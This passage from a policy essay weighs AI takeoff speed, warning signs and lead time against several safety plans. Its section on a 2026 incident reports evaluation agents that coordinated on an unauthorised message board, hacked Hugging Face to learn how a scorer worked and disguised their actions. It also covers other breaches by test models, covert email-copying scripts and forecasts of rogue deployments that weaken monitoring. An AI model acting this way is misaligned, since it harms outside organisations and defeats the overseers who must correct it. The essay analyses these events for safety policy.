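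The same figures are relevant to whether safety research will keep up. In one week of July, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. But Plan C expects its leading company to put most of its effort into safety during the pause, which would be a very large increase from 6 percent.

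### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

AI that speeds up research doesn't necessarily cause a runaway takeoff, because ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

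They ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster even if companies added no more researchers or chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research, and more research produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

where *r* is how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, *e* is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

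Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate *c* at 6.5, so making algorithms 1 percent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the index. This means *e* has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

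The evidence suggests a lower number. After Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, its engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of roughly 9 percent per point, which makes *r* × *e* × *c* about 0.6.

A loop of this strength could still make progress much faster, even though progress wouldn't keep accelerating indefinitely. If each improvement leads to another that is 60 percent as large, the series 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … adds up to 2.5, so any outside boost has two and a half times the effect it would have without the loop.

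The 9 percent figure is not very reassuring, because it is an average over a period when the benefit per point was probably rising. If the benefit rose steadily from zero to 17 percent, the average would be about 9 percent, but the newest models would already be past the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent.

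Other considerations suggest the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people's work is only one part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 percent per point. The calculation therefore supports "probably not yet" but is only weak evidence about next year.

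The loop could also start and then stall. AI might greatly improve the code that runs calculations on chips, but if that code is already 50 percent efficient, its efficiency can at most double. New algorithms may need more computing power before they pay off, or research may run short of chips for experiments. A research note for METR (2026) says that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of these limits and that a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

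The speed of a takeoff also depends on how long each round of AI improving AI takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't become infinitely fast unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round takes three months, a government that needs a year to respond will see four rounds go by. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into six months. Real rounds include training runs and experiments, which take time even when AI does all the thinking, so the halving would have to stop at some point, but it could stop too late to help the government.

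### Can progress stop at expert level?

Mitchell Porter, who argued with Kokotajlo online, thinks Plan A's long pause at expert level would be impossible. He expects millions of expert-level AIs to produce superintelligence within a few years.

One of the plan's authors asked in response who would build it, arguing that research on legal chips would be heavily regulated and completely open to view. A secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, the author said, and would struggle to use the legal AIs for its research unnoticed. Porter answered that he was worried instead that a million AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would escape political control, however strict the rules were.

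The paper answers the first version of the argument well. An AI with a brilliant idea still needs chips to test it, and if new algorithms help mainly at large scale, a small hidden project benefits less from them. The paper says less about the second version, where the danger comes from the legal AIs. Having AIs watch each other would work against a single rogue model but might fail if many of the models were misaligned and cooperated.

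Porter's argument also gives some reason for hope, because if expert-level AIs could work out how to build superintelligence in three years, they might make similarly fast progress on alignment. Plan A might then not need to hold them at that level until 2040. But this would require AIs that do the research honestly, and the plan doesn't assume it will have such AIs at the start. The speed of progress in the 2030s would thus depend more on whether the monitoring worked and the deal lasted than on how difficult AI research is.

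### If progress is slower than expected

All this assumes that very capable AI is coming soon. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander concedes that he is "wrong about everything" if the world is only on track for a few impressive innovations in the 2040s.

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) criticised a forecast of AGI by 2027 and warned of the harm that wrongly expecting AGI so soon could do. He argued that leaders who think the next few years will decide everything can justify almost any measure, such as nationalising AI companies or shutting out foreign researchers. With another decade, they could instead make progress on safety and build trust between countries. His technical case has held up poorly, since it included the claim that language models can't reason, but his point about policy doesn't depend on it.

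A slowdown that comes too early delays medical and economic benefits, and it may also be over by the time it is needed. Suppose governments sign a deal in 2029 to prevent a takeoff that wouldn't have come until 2045. At the 9 percent yearly risk of collapse used earlier, the deal has only about a 22 percent chance of lasting that long (0.91^16). Governments would have asked companies and voters to make sacrifices for 16 years with no visible danger, and both groups would be harder to persuade a second time.

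Early safety research may turn out to be about the wrong kind of AI. If the world had paused AI development before 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, it would probably have had to throw out much of what it learned. One Plan A co-author uses this example to argue that the length of a slowdown matters less than what people do with it. The co-author guesses that the chance of a great future is 95 percent after ten well-run years under Plan A, 50 percent after ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20 percent with no slowdown. The 95 percent looks high next to Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15 percent risk of catastrophe under the same plan.

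Governments can avoid part of this problem by preparing early and slowing down later. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Having the hardware ready would save a year or two if the takeoff came early, when time would be shortest. If the takeoff came late, the money lost would be small compared with the cost of an unnecessary halt.

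### Months, years or decades

How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts. A six-month takeoff that began in 2045 would leave nearly two decades to prepare, while most governments would be unready for a five-year takeoff that began in 2027. The table is based on the assumption that takeoff starts soon.

| Plans | Takeoff lasts months | Takeoff lasts years | Takeoff lasts decades |
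|---|---|---|---|
| International agreement | Too late to begin, unless the terms and hardware already exist | Can work if governments start early | Ample time to negotiate, but a deal may lapse before it is needed |
| One careful leader | Possible without governments, but alignment may take longer than the lead | More time to correct mistakes, and more time for rivals to catch up | A lead of a few months matters little, and laws can replace voluntary restraint |
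| Deterrence | Spies may notice too late, and leaders must decide in a hurry | Time to detect a project, give warnings and escalate gradually | Less reason to attack, but projects have time to protect themselves |
| Resilience | Attackers get new tools before institutions can adapt | Works where institutions adapt quickly | Works much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect |

None of the plans does well if takeoff lasts months. Plan C comes closest because a company can act without waiting for a treaty.

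### What would settle the matter

The most useful missing number is *e*, the amount of extra research a company gets from a slightly better AI. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see randomised trials to measure it. A company could give a new model to some research teams, leave others with the previous one, and compare how much each group achieves. The comparison has to include the time teams spend waiting for chips or checking the AI's work, which a count of lines of code would miss.

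An easier method is to ask research managers how much faster they would make progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would speed up progress only a little, computing power is the bottleneck, and adding millions of AI researchers would help less than it seems. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI. No public data shows how much of it goes to running AI.

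Watching the overall pace of progress is a poor substitute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid even when the loop is not self-amplifying. A government might therefore act too late if it waited for visible acceleration, or too early if it treated every fast year as a takeoff. The trials could distinguish the two cases, but only AI companies can run them, and the companies would have to repeat them with every new model because *e* is probably rising.

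## Will there be clear warnings, and will anyone act on them?

The figures that would best show a takeoff coming are ones only AI companies can collect, and few plans expect a government to act on them. They expect it to act because an AI system has done something alarming. Such a warning is useful only if four things are true:

1. It comes before a catastrophe.
2. Somebody detects it and tells the people who could act on it.
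3. Those people agree on the cause.
4. They respond in a way that makes a catastrophe less likely.

Plan A needs all four. Its deal follows several alarming events, and the US government has to conclude from them that AI itself is the danger and that China must slow down too. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what comes next. The AI Futures Project can prepare a plan but can't control whether a crisis occurs. The MIRI draft also needs all four, because it acknowledges that the political will for a halt is missing.

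Under Plan C, a company's leaders could pause after a warning that nobody outside the company hears about, as long as they notice it and interpret it correctly. A resilience plan needs wide disclosure, because a hospital can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. But it needs less agreement about the cause, because the same repair protects the hospital from both a criminal and a runaway AI.

The plans also differ on what the right response would be. In November 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds responded to the year's incidents by asking the White House for faster work on defensive AI tools and for security standards for AI agents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor, who want resilience, could call that a success, but supporters of Plan A could not, because neither measure would do much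 to slow the race.

Several warnings help less than they seem to, because they may all fail for the same reason. Each time, the same companies decide what to disclose and the same governments decide how to respond. A government that has ignored many earlier incidents is likely to ignore the next one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents (copies of the models working on their own) isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

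The dates come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*:

- Late May: an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff looked into it and let the evaluation continue.
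- 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible.
- 19 July: OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models had done it.
- 26 August: OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports.

This was clearly a warning, and it came before any catastrophe. The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal data and gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, but nobody was hurt.

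Detection went less well. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the hack, but for about eight of those days OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed. The June alert is more troubling because the monitoring had worked, and people at the company looked at the result and decided it wasn't serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

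RAND has run a crisis exercise in which participants advise the president about a cyberattack that the government can't trace, and learn about a week later that it came from uncontrolled AI agents. Hugging Face was in a similar position for five days, until OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source. If a developer noticed nothing or kept quiet, victims might wait much longer for an explanation.

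### How long it took to tell anyone

Other developers had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). By late August, Meta had also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

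An OpenAI agent also breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After discovering the breach, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. The press was covering the case by 23 September. OpenAI apologised, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

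These delays are typical. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, counted 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the median time from the first harmful act to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 percent of the cases came with a full account of the root cause. The count leaves out cases that companies still haven't disclosed, so the true median is probably longer. If AI research ran at four times its old speed, it would make about nine months' worth of progress in 70 days.

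Few laws would have required the companies to report quickly. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and starting in 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. But Fischer and Presta say that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition of such an incident. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

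Outside investigators therefore depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for six days and gave them more than a thousand transcripts. It also decided which dates they could examine, excluded the later compromise of its own infrastructure, and had the right to redact non-public information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. They also say they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but a government relying on such reports should want investigators who can examine a company without its permission.

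A later disclosure was better, with OpenAI revealing a near miss within weeks. On 18 November, it reported that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but said it was uncertain.

### Bad tests or bad behaviour?

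Dan Lahav runs Irregular Security, the firm that oversaw tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google hacked outside systems. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he blames the hacks on human error and time pressure. He says his staff hadn't set up the isolation as intended and that the models didn't subvert any safeguards. He calls the fix "very straightforward" and puts the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade very close to zero.

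Others considered the Hugging Face attack much worse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it a significant loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. To her, the attack feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover that begins with AIs taking over the company that made them.

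Lahav and Cotra are mostly talking about different events. Lahav is explaining tests that his firm oversaw, while the Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation that OpenAI ran. Better isolation would probably have prevented that attack, but poor isolation doesn't explain why hundreds of agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour.

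A reader of Cotra's post suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator helped. This explains much of their behavior, but it doesn't easily explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Even if it's right, it isn't very reassuring, because an AI that attacks another company to pass a test is not doing what its developer intended.

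The disagreement matters because each cause has a different remedy. A badly configured test needs a better sandbox, and a training reward that encourages cheating needs new training. If the agents have goals that nobody knows how to remove, the developer may need to stop. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such inquiries to establish, among other things, whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fix would work. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

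### Would the worst failures be visible?

Kokotajlo's worry about hidden failures was mostly theoretical until this year. The Hugging Face agents researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained at least one disguised action, though all the ones the investigators saw were small.

The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool people. She wrote in August 2026 that within six months, frontier agents would probably be able to establish a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning copies of an AI that keep working there without the company's knowledge. Those copies could recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring while the company handed more of its work to the same systems. Her six-month forecast is only about the first step, though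 some readers thought she was predicting a takeover in that time. She isn't sure there will be another warning as clear as this one, because later agents could cover their tracks and companies could hide problems instead of fixing them.

The usual reply is that weaker systems fail visibly first. The ability to deceive people should improve gradually, like other abilities, so AIs that try to hide something and fail should appear before AIs that succeed. Google DeepMind relies on this in its approach, which is based on the assumption that developers can test their methods as they go. The events of July also support this reply, since the agents left behind tens of thousands of messages and outsiders who had a few days on site found the disguised actions.

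This is a good reason to expect a period of visible failures, but we can't tell from it how long that period will last. The period may be happening now, and developers could shorten it by accident if they train away only the failures they can see.

The number of known incidents can fall while the true number rises. Suppose AI agents attempt something forbidden 100 times in one year and monitors catch 80 percent of the attempts. The next year there are 300 attempts, but the agents are stealthier and monitors catch only 20 percent. Known incidents fall from 80 to 60 even though attempts have tripled. A company can't tell this apart from real improvement unless it knows what share of attempts its monitors catch. It could estimate that share by instructing AIs to misbehave and counting how often the monitors catch them, though an AI that is really trying to hide may be harder to catch than one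 following instructions to misbehave.

### When alarm speeds up the race

Even a warning that everybody sees could make things worse if it leaves a government with only a partial understanding of superintelligence. A government that hardly thinks about superintelligence might still slow AI down because voters worry about jobs, deepfakes and their children's safety. One that fully understood it might also slow AI down, after concluding that nobody, including itself, could build superintelligence safely yet. The danger is a government in between, which has grasped how much power AI could bring but thinks the main threat is China getting it first. That government has a reason to support its AI companies and to see every limit on them as helping China.

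A warning could push a government into that position. Much depends on which explanation the public accepts in the first days and weeks. If people blame criminals, foreign enemies or careless engineering, the obvious response is to give better AI to the right people.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. In a November letter, Senators Cantwell and Rounds listed rogue AI alongside a Chinese-made model that had tried to connect to a server in China during a test.

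Voters may be less willing to take the industry's side. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from the 2026 midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some may have been thinking about electricity bills, and the figure doesn't show what voters want done, but it suggests that alarm doesn't automatically lead to support for a race.

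The argument gives people who want a slowdown a reason to explain why winning the race wouldn't protect the winner before a warning comes, since there will be little time to do it afterwards. It isn't a reason to keep warnings quiet, because a government that learned about AI's power from its generals but never heard about the accidents would be even more likely to race.

### Thalidomide and the bomb

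Shocks can change policy. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) points out that the September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. But within two years the United States had also invaded Iraq, which had no part in the attacks.

A better precedent is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. When Americans learned in 1962 what they had escaped, Congress passed a law within a few months, still in force today, that requires companies to prove new drugs work before selling them.

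Conditions for acting were unusually good. Doctors agreed on the cause, no rival power stood to gain from America's caution, and Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress. The bill grew out of his investigation of high prices, and the law's best-known requirement is about whether drugs work, although thalidomide's problem was safety. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it. This supports Alexander's case for publishing a plan before the crisis, but it also suggests that in a crisis governments may adopt whichever plan happens to be ready.

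Hiroshima was a much clearer warning than anything AI has produced, and nobody disputed the cause. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

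The two countries did respond to a later warning, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The next year they set up a hotline and joined Britain in banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Those measures lasted, but the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until the 1980s. Even the partial test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima. Plan A requires rivals to reach a far more demanding agreement within a few years of the first serious warning.

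### If the warnings fail

Without clear warnings, international agreements probably won't begin, though their supporters could still build verification hardware and draft the terms. Ambiguous warnings might lead to a short pause or stricter rules for tests but leave the race otherwise unchanged. A misread warning could do more damage. If runaway AI agents attacked an American bank and the US government blamed China for a week, talks on an agreement might collapse.

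The leaders of a careful company have to interpret the evidence while rivals are catching up, and they will be tempted to choose the most innocent explanation because it lets them carry on. If there are no warnings at all, they have little reason to use their lead for safety work, and they may hand over to AIs that have merely become good at hiding the warning signs.

Ambiguous warnings are most dangerous for plans that rely on deterrence. MAIM already requires governments to distinguish a bid for dominance from a harmless data centre, and a rogue AI's attack might look exactly like a rival's sabotage. Plans that rely on resilience handle ambiguity best, because each minor attack shows defenders what to repair. But defenders can't learn from failures that stay hidden, so a society that had learned to stop familiar attacks could still be helpless against the first serious one.

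If the staff had responded to the 27 June alert by stopping the evaluation, finding out why the agents were communicating and fixing the isolation before starting again, the break-in at Hugging Face probably wouldn't have happened. Hardly anyone would then have heard about the alert, so the public record makes companies look worse at heeding warnings than they are.

For a government, a reasonable standard is that officials hear of an incident within days, investigators with full access agree on its cause, and somebody gives something up to make a change that addresses that cause and is still in force a year later. The Hugging Face attack hasn't met this standard so far. OpenAI paused some of its work, and the main federal response by December 2026 was a voluntary accord, as WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes. Congress may still do more,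 but a new law would have to stay in force until at least late 2027 to meet the one-year requirement, and Cotra's six months end in February.

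## Is there a lead to spend on safety?

A company that takes a warning seriously needs time to act on it, and without a treaty that time has to come out of its lead. The company spends its lead by slowing down, or by moving staff and computing power from making its AI stronger to making it safer, until its nearest rival catches up. If it is three months ahead, it can stop for three months or work at half its rival's speed for six.

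### Ahead of whom?

A company's lead over other companies limits how long it can slow down for safety on its own, while America's lead over China limits how long all the American companies could slow down together, by agreement or under government orders. A single American company can't use the lead over China by itself, because if it stopped, other American companies would probably pass it before any Chinese company did. The lead over open models, which anyone can download and run, is roughly how long only a few companies will have a dangerous ability.

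The research institute Epoch AI tracks these leads with its Capabilities Index. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, first place on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had stayed there longest, for about a year. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months.

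Seven weeks understates how long a company stays ahead, because Epoch counts models, and a company's new model can replace its own old one. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini led from September 2024 until o1 replaced it in December. Google didn't take the record until the end of March 2025, so OpenAI was ahead for six and a half months. Some changes in the lead may also be noise. OpenAI's o3 retook the record from Google with 147.1 points against 144.6, but the margins of error overlap.

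*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. The four-month figure measures how long ago the best closed models had the scores that open models have now. A developer planning a pause needs to know how long open models will take to reach the closed models' current scores, which may be longer. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so gaining 8 points at that rate would take about seven months. The two figures probably differ because the closed models had just made a large jump.

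Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind on hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Six to eight months ahead of China

Epoch AI estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a more recent figure of six and a half months. This evidence overlaps with the evidence on open models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open.

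The size of the measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek selected for its V4 model, V4 matched American models that were about two months old, though DeepSeek's own paper put V4 three to six months behind, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. CAISI (2026) found a gap of about eight months. CAISI is a US government body with a national interest in the answer, but its figure deserves more trust than one based on tests the developer picked, because it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included two that models were unlikely to have seen in training.

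Some reports measure the gap as a percentage of test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for the 6 percent figure, which is for June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gives about 3 percent for October. These percentages don't convert into months, and the gap shrinks once a test becomes easy for all models. In CAISI's results, V4 scored 97 percent on one mathematics test and the best American model scored 100. On a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 and the best American model scored 78.

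Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, caused alarm in July 2026 when it beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. Axios' headline was *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But K3 was well behind on hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, though CAISI cautions that its estimate of K3's hacking ability comes from a single test with 41 tasks. For a company planning a pause, AI research is the skill that matters most, because it determines how fast a rival can catch up, but none of these comparisons measures it directly.

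Release dates also give outsiders little information about the lead in unreleased models, because outsiders don't know how long each developer waits to release a finished model. If the leader waits four months and its rival waits one, a seven-month gap between releases means the leader finished its model ten months earlier. If the waiting times are reversed, the leader finished only four months earlier.

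### What is left of three months

Suppose a company has an unreleased model that its nearest rival would need three months to match without help. The company stops making its AI more capable and works on safety, but information leaks out.

| What the rival gets | Time left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 months |
| Published results, which save it two weeks | 2.5 months |
| The model's outputs as well, which halve the remaining gap | 1.25 months |
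| The model itself, through theft | Almost none |

Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. The halving is based on an Institute for Progress estimate that Heffernan (2026) reports second-hand in *United States vs China*, and the two weeks are invented. The company could prevent distillation by not selling access to the model, but it would lose the income. The measured gap between American and Chinese products already includes the effect of distillation, so subtracting that effect from the gap would count it twice.

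Under Plan C, the company also has to save part of its lead for the AIs it hands over to. If it has 1.25 months of lead left and saves one month, the pause lasts about a week.

The company's lead started within the two to nine months that Greenblatt assumes for Plan C, but the first two leaks alone cut it to less than two months. Even nine months is less than the year or more that Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take.

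Plan C has a smaller goal than solving alignment, though. The company only has to make its AIs trustworthy enough to continue the work. A few months might make a real difference to that, but it seems very unlikely that a week would.

### When research speeds up

If AI speeds up the leader's safety research, the leader can get more of it done in each month of the pause. But AI can speed up the rival too, especially if the rival can buy access to the leader's older models.

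If the rival would need *L* months to catch up at today's pace, and its research now runs *r* times as fast, the pause lasts *L*/*r* months. If the leader's safety research runs *s* times as fast, the leader gets *sL*/*r* months' worth of safety work. With a three-month lead, *s* = 4 and *r* = 2, it gets six months' worth of work in six weeks. With *s* = 2 and *r* = 4, it gets six weeks' worth in about three weeks. Either way, it has less than three months for anything that depends on people, such as persuading a government to act.

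A takeoff can also make a lead look bigger without making it last longer. Suppose the leader gets an AI that makes its research four times as fast, and the rival gets an equally good one three months later. By then the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in a year. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that something like this may already be widening America's lead. But the rival's research is now four times as fast too, so it can cover the same ground in three months. The leader's AI may be far more powerful than its rival's, but the leader can't pause any longer than before.

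### Ways to widen a lead

People who want to rely on a lead can answer that the size of today's gap isn't fixed. America has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculates that this should give America a 13-month lead, and that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation.

Those figures suggest that stopping distillation would extend the lead more than adding chips would. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same number of months, it adds 3.25 months without distillation or about 1.6 with it. Extending the lead from 6.5 months to 13 by adding chips would take four more doublings, for a 256-fold advantage, while stopping distillation would have the same effect at 16-fold. The calculation is rough, but it is a reason to take measures against distillation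 seriously.

American companies and officials are pursuing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says that these measures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Better security would protect against theft, which can erase any lead at once. Government backing could also help, and Greenblatt's Plan B assumes that this backing would gain one to three years.

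Most of these measures do little for a company whose nearest rival is also American. Export controls don't apply to that rival, which can buy the same chips.

The other defence is Greenblatt and Larsen's point that a rival who copies the leader slows down when the leader does. If copying supplies half of a rival's speed, the rival works at half speed once it has nothing new to copy, and a six-month lead lasts a year. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point to people who think America can't risk slowing down, arguing that China couldn't keep up without American help. This is a good argument for a slowdown by all the leading American companies, but a much weaker one for a slowdown by one company alone, because Chinese developers could copy the others.

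### "Then what?"

Even a long lead doesn't help safety if the leader won't use it to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that they should therefore keep the lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing to China drives the debate more than test results do, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

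Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what the winner would do next. He assumes the winner is one or two years ahead and points out that its success would start the race it was trying to win, because rivals would then know AGI was possible and feel they had to hurry. He also asks who would carry out the winner's strategy, and why anyone should expect politicians to follow it rather than choose something easier.

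One answer is to ask the new AIs for a plan. Gwern calls this unserious if the leader already refuses to carry out the only plans that would work. The objection applies to Plan C if rivals won't use the leader's alignment method, because the leader's AIs would then have to outpace, restrict or sabotage those rivals. A leader that would refuse all three should know that before it starts racing.

Gwern's historical example is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders carried on after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb programme. America then had the only atomic bombs for four years but didn't turn that lead into lasting control. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts a similar outcome for superintelligence, with Chinese laboratories probably following closely unless the first advantage is immediately decisive.

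Some of Gwern's premises look dated. He thought America could easily win because only one side was racing, and people discussing *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* disagree about how well such views have held up. But if the lead is six to eight months, the winner has even less time to answer his question.

A different answer is to use the lead to end the competition by agreement. In a reply to a reader of *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition*, its author argues that everyone on Earth would have to follow a commitment to stop the creation of superintelligence. The author also thinks that whatever would make winning possible would make cooperation possible too. If so, a careful leader would need much of what Plan A needs.

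Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supported some kind of slowdown, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems ready for one. This is awkward because the companies' leads are short, and only governments could make sure that the longer lead is spent on safety.

### If the lead is weeks, unknown or gone

A short or uncertain lead is most damaging to plans that rely on one careful leader. With a lead of a few weeks, a company can fix faults it already understands and share its safety methods, but it can't do much new research before a rival catches up. Not knowing the size of the lead may be worse. A company that believes it has six months might plan a four-month pause and be overtaken halfway through, with its safety work unfinished. If the lead is already gone, the company has to persuade its rivals to slow down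 with it, which makes Plan C a small version of an international agreement.

International agreements need a lead much less, because no company has to hold everyone else back. A tiny lead would even give America less to lose by signing. But Plan A expects China to accept a tie partly because it is behind, and that reason would disappear if China caught up. If neither side knew who was ahead, both might refuse to sign because each expected to win.

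For deterrence, a short lead makes it less likely that one state will gain total power, but it leaves rivals less time to notice a bid for it and respond. A lead of unknown size is more dangerous because a government might attack a project that isn't ahead.

Resilience depends mainly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If criminals can download a model with a dangerous ability four months after that ability first appears, hospitals and power companies have about four months to prepare, or longer if developers delay their own releases. Few large organisations can replace their computer systems that quickly.

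### How to find out

The most direct way to measure the lead between American companies would be to give all their best unreleased models the same secret tests on the same day. The tests should include AI research tasks. CAISI could run them and tell each company only how far ahead or behind it was, since publishing the results might encourage other companies to speed up. Companies would also have to report when they finished each model, so that CAISI could convert differences in scores into months.

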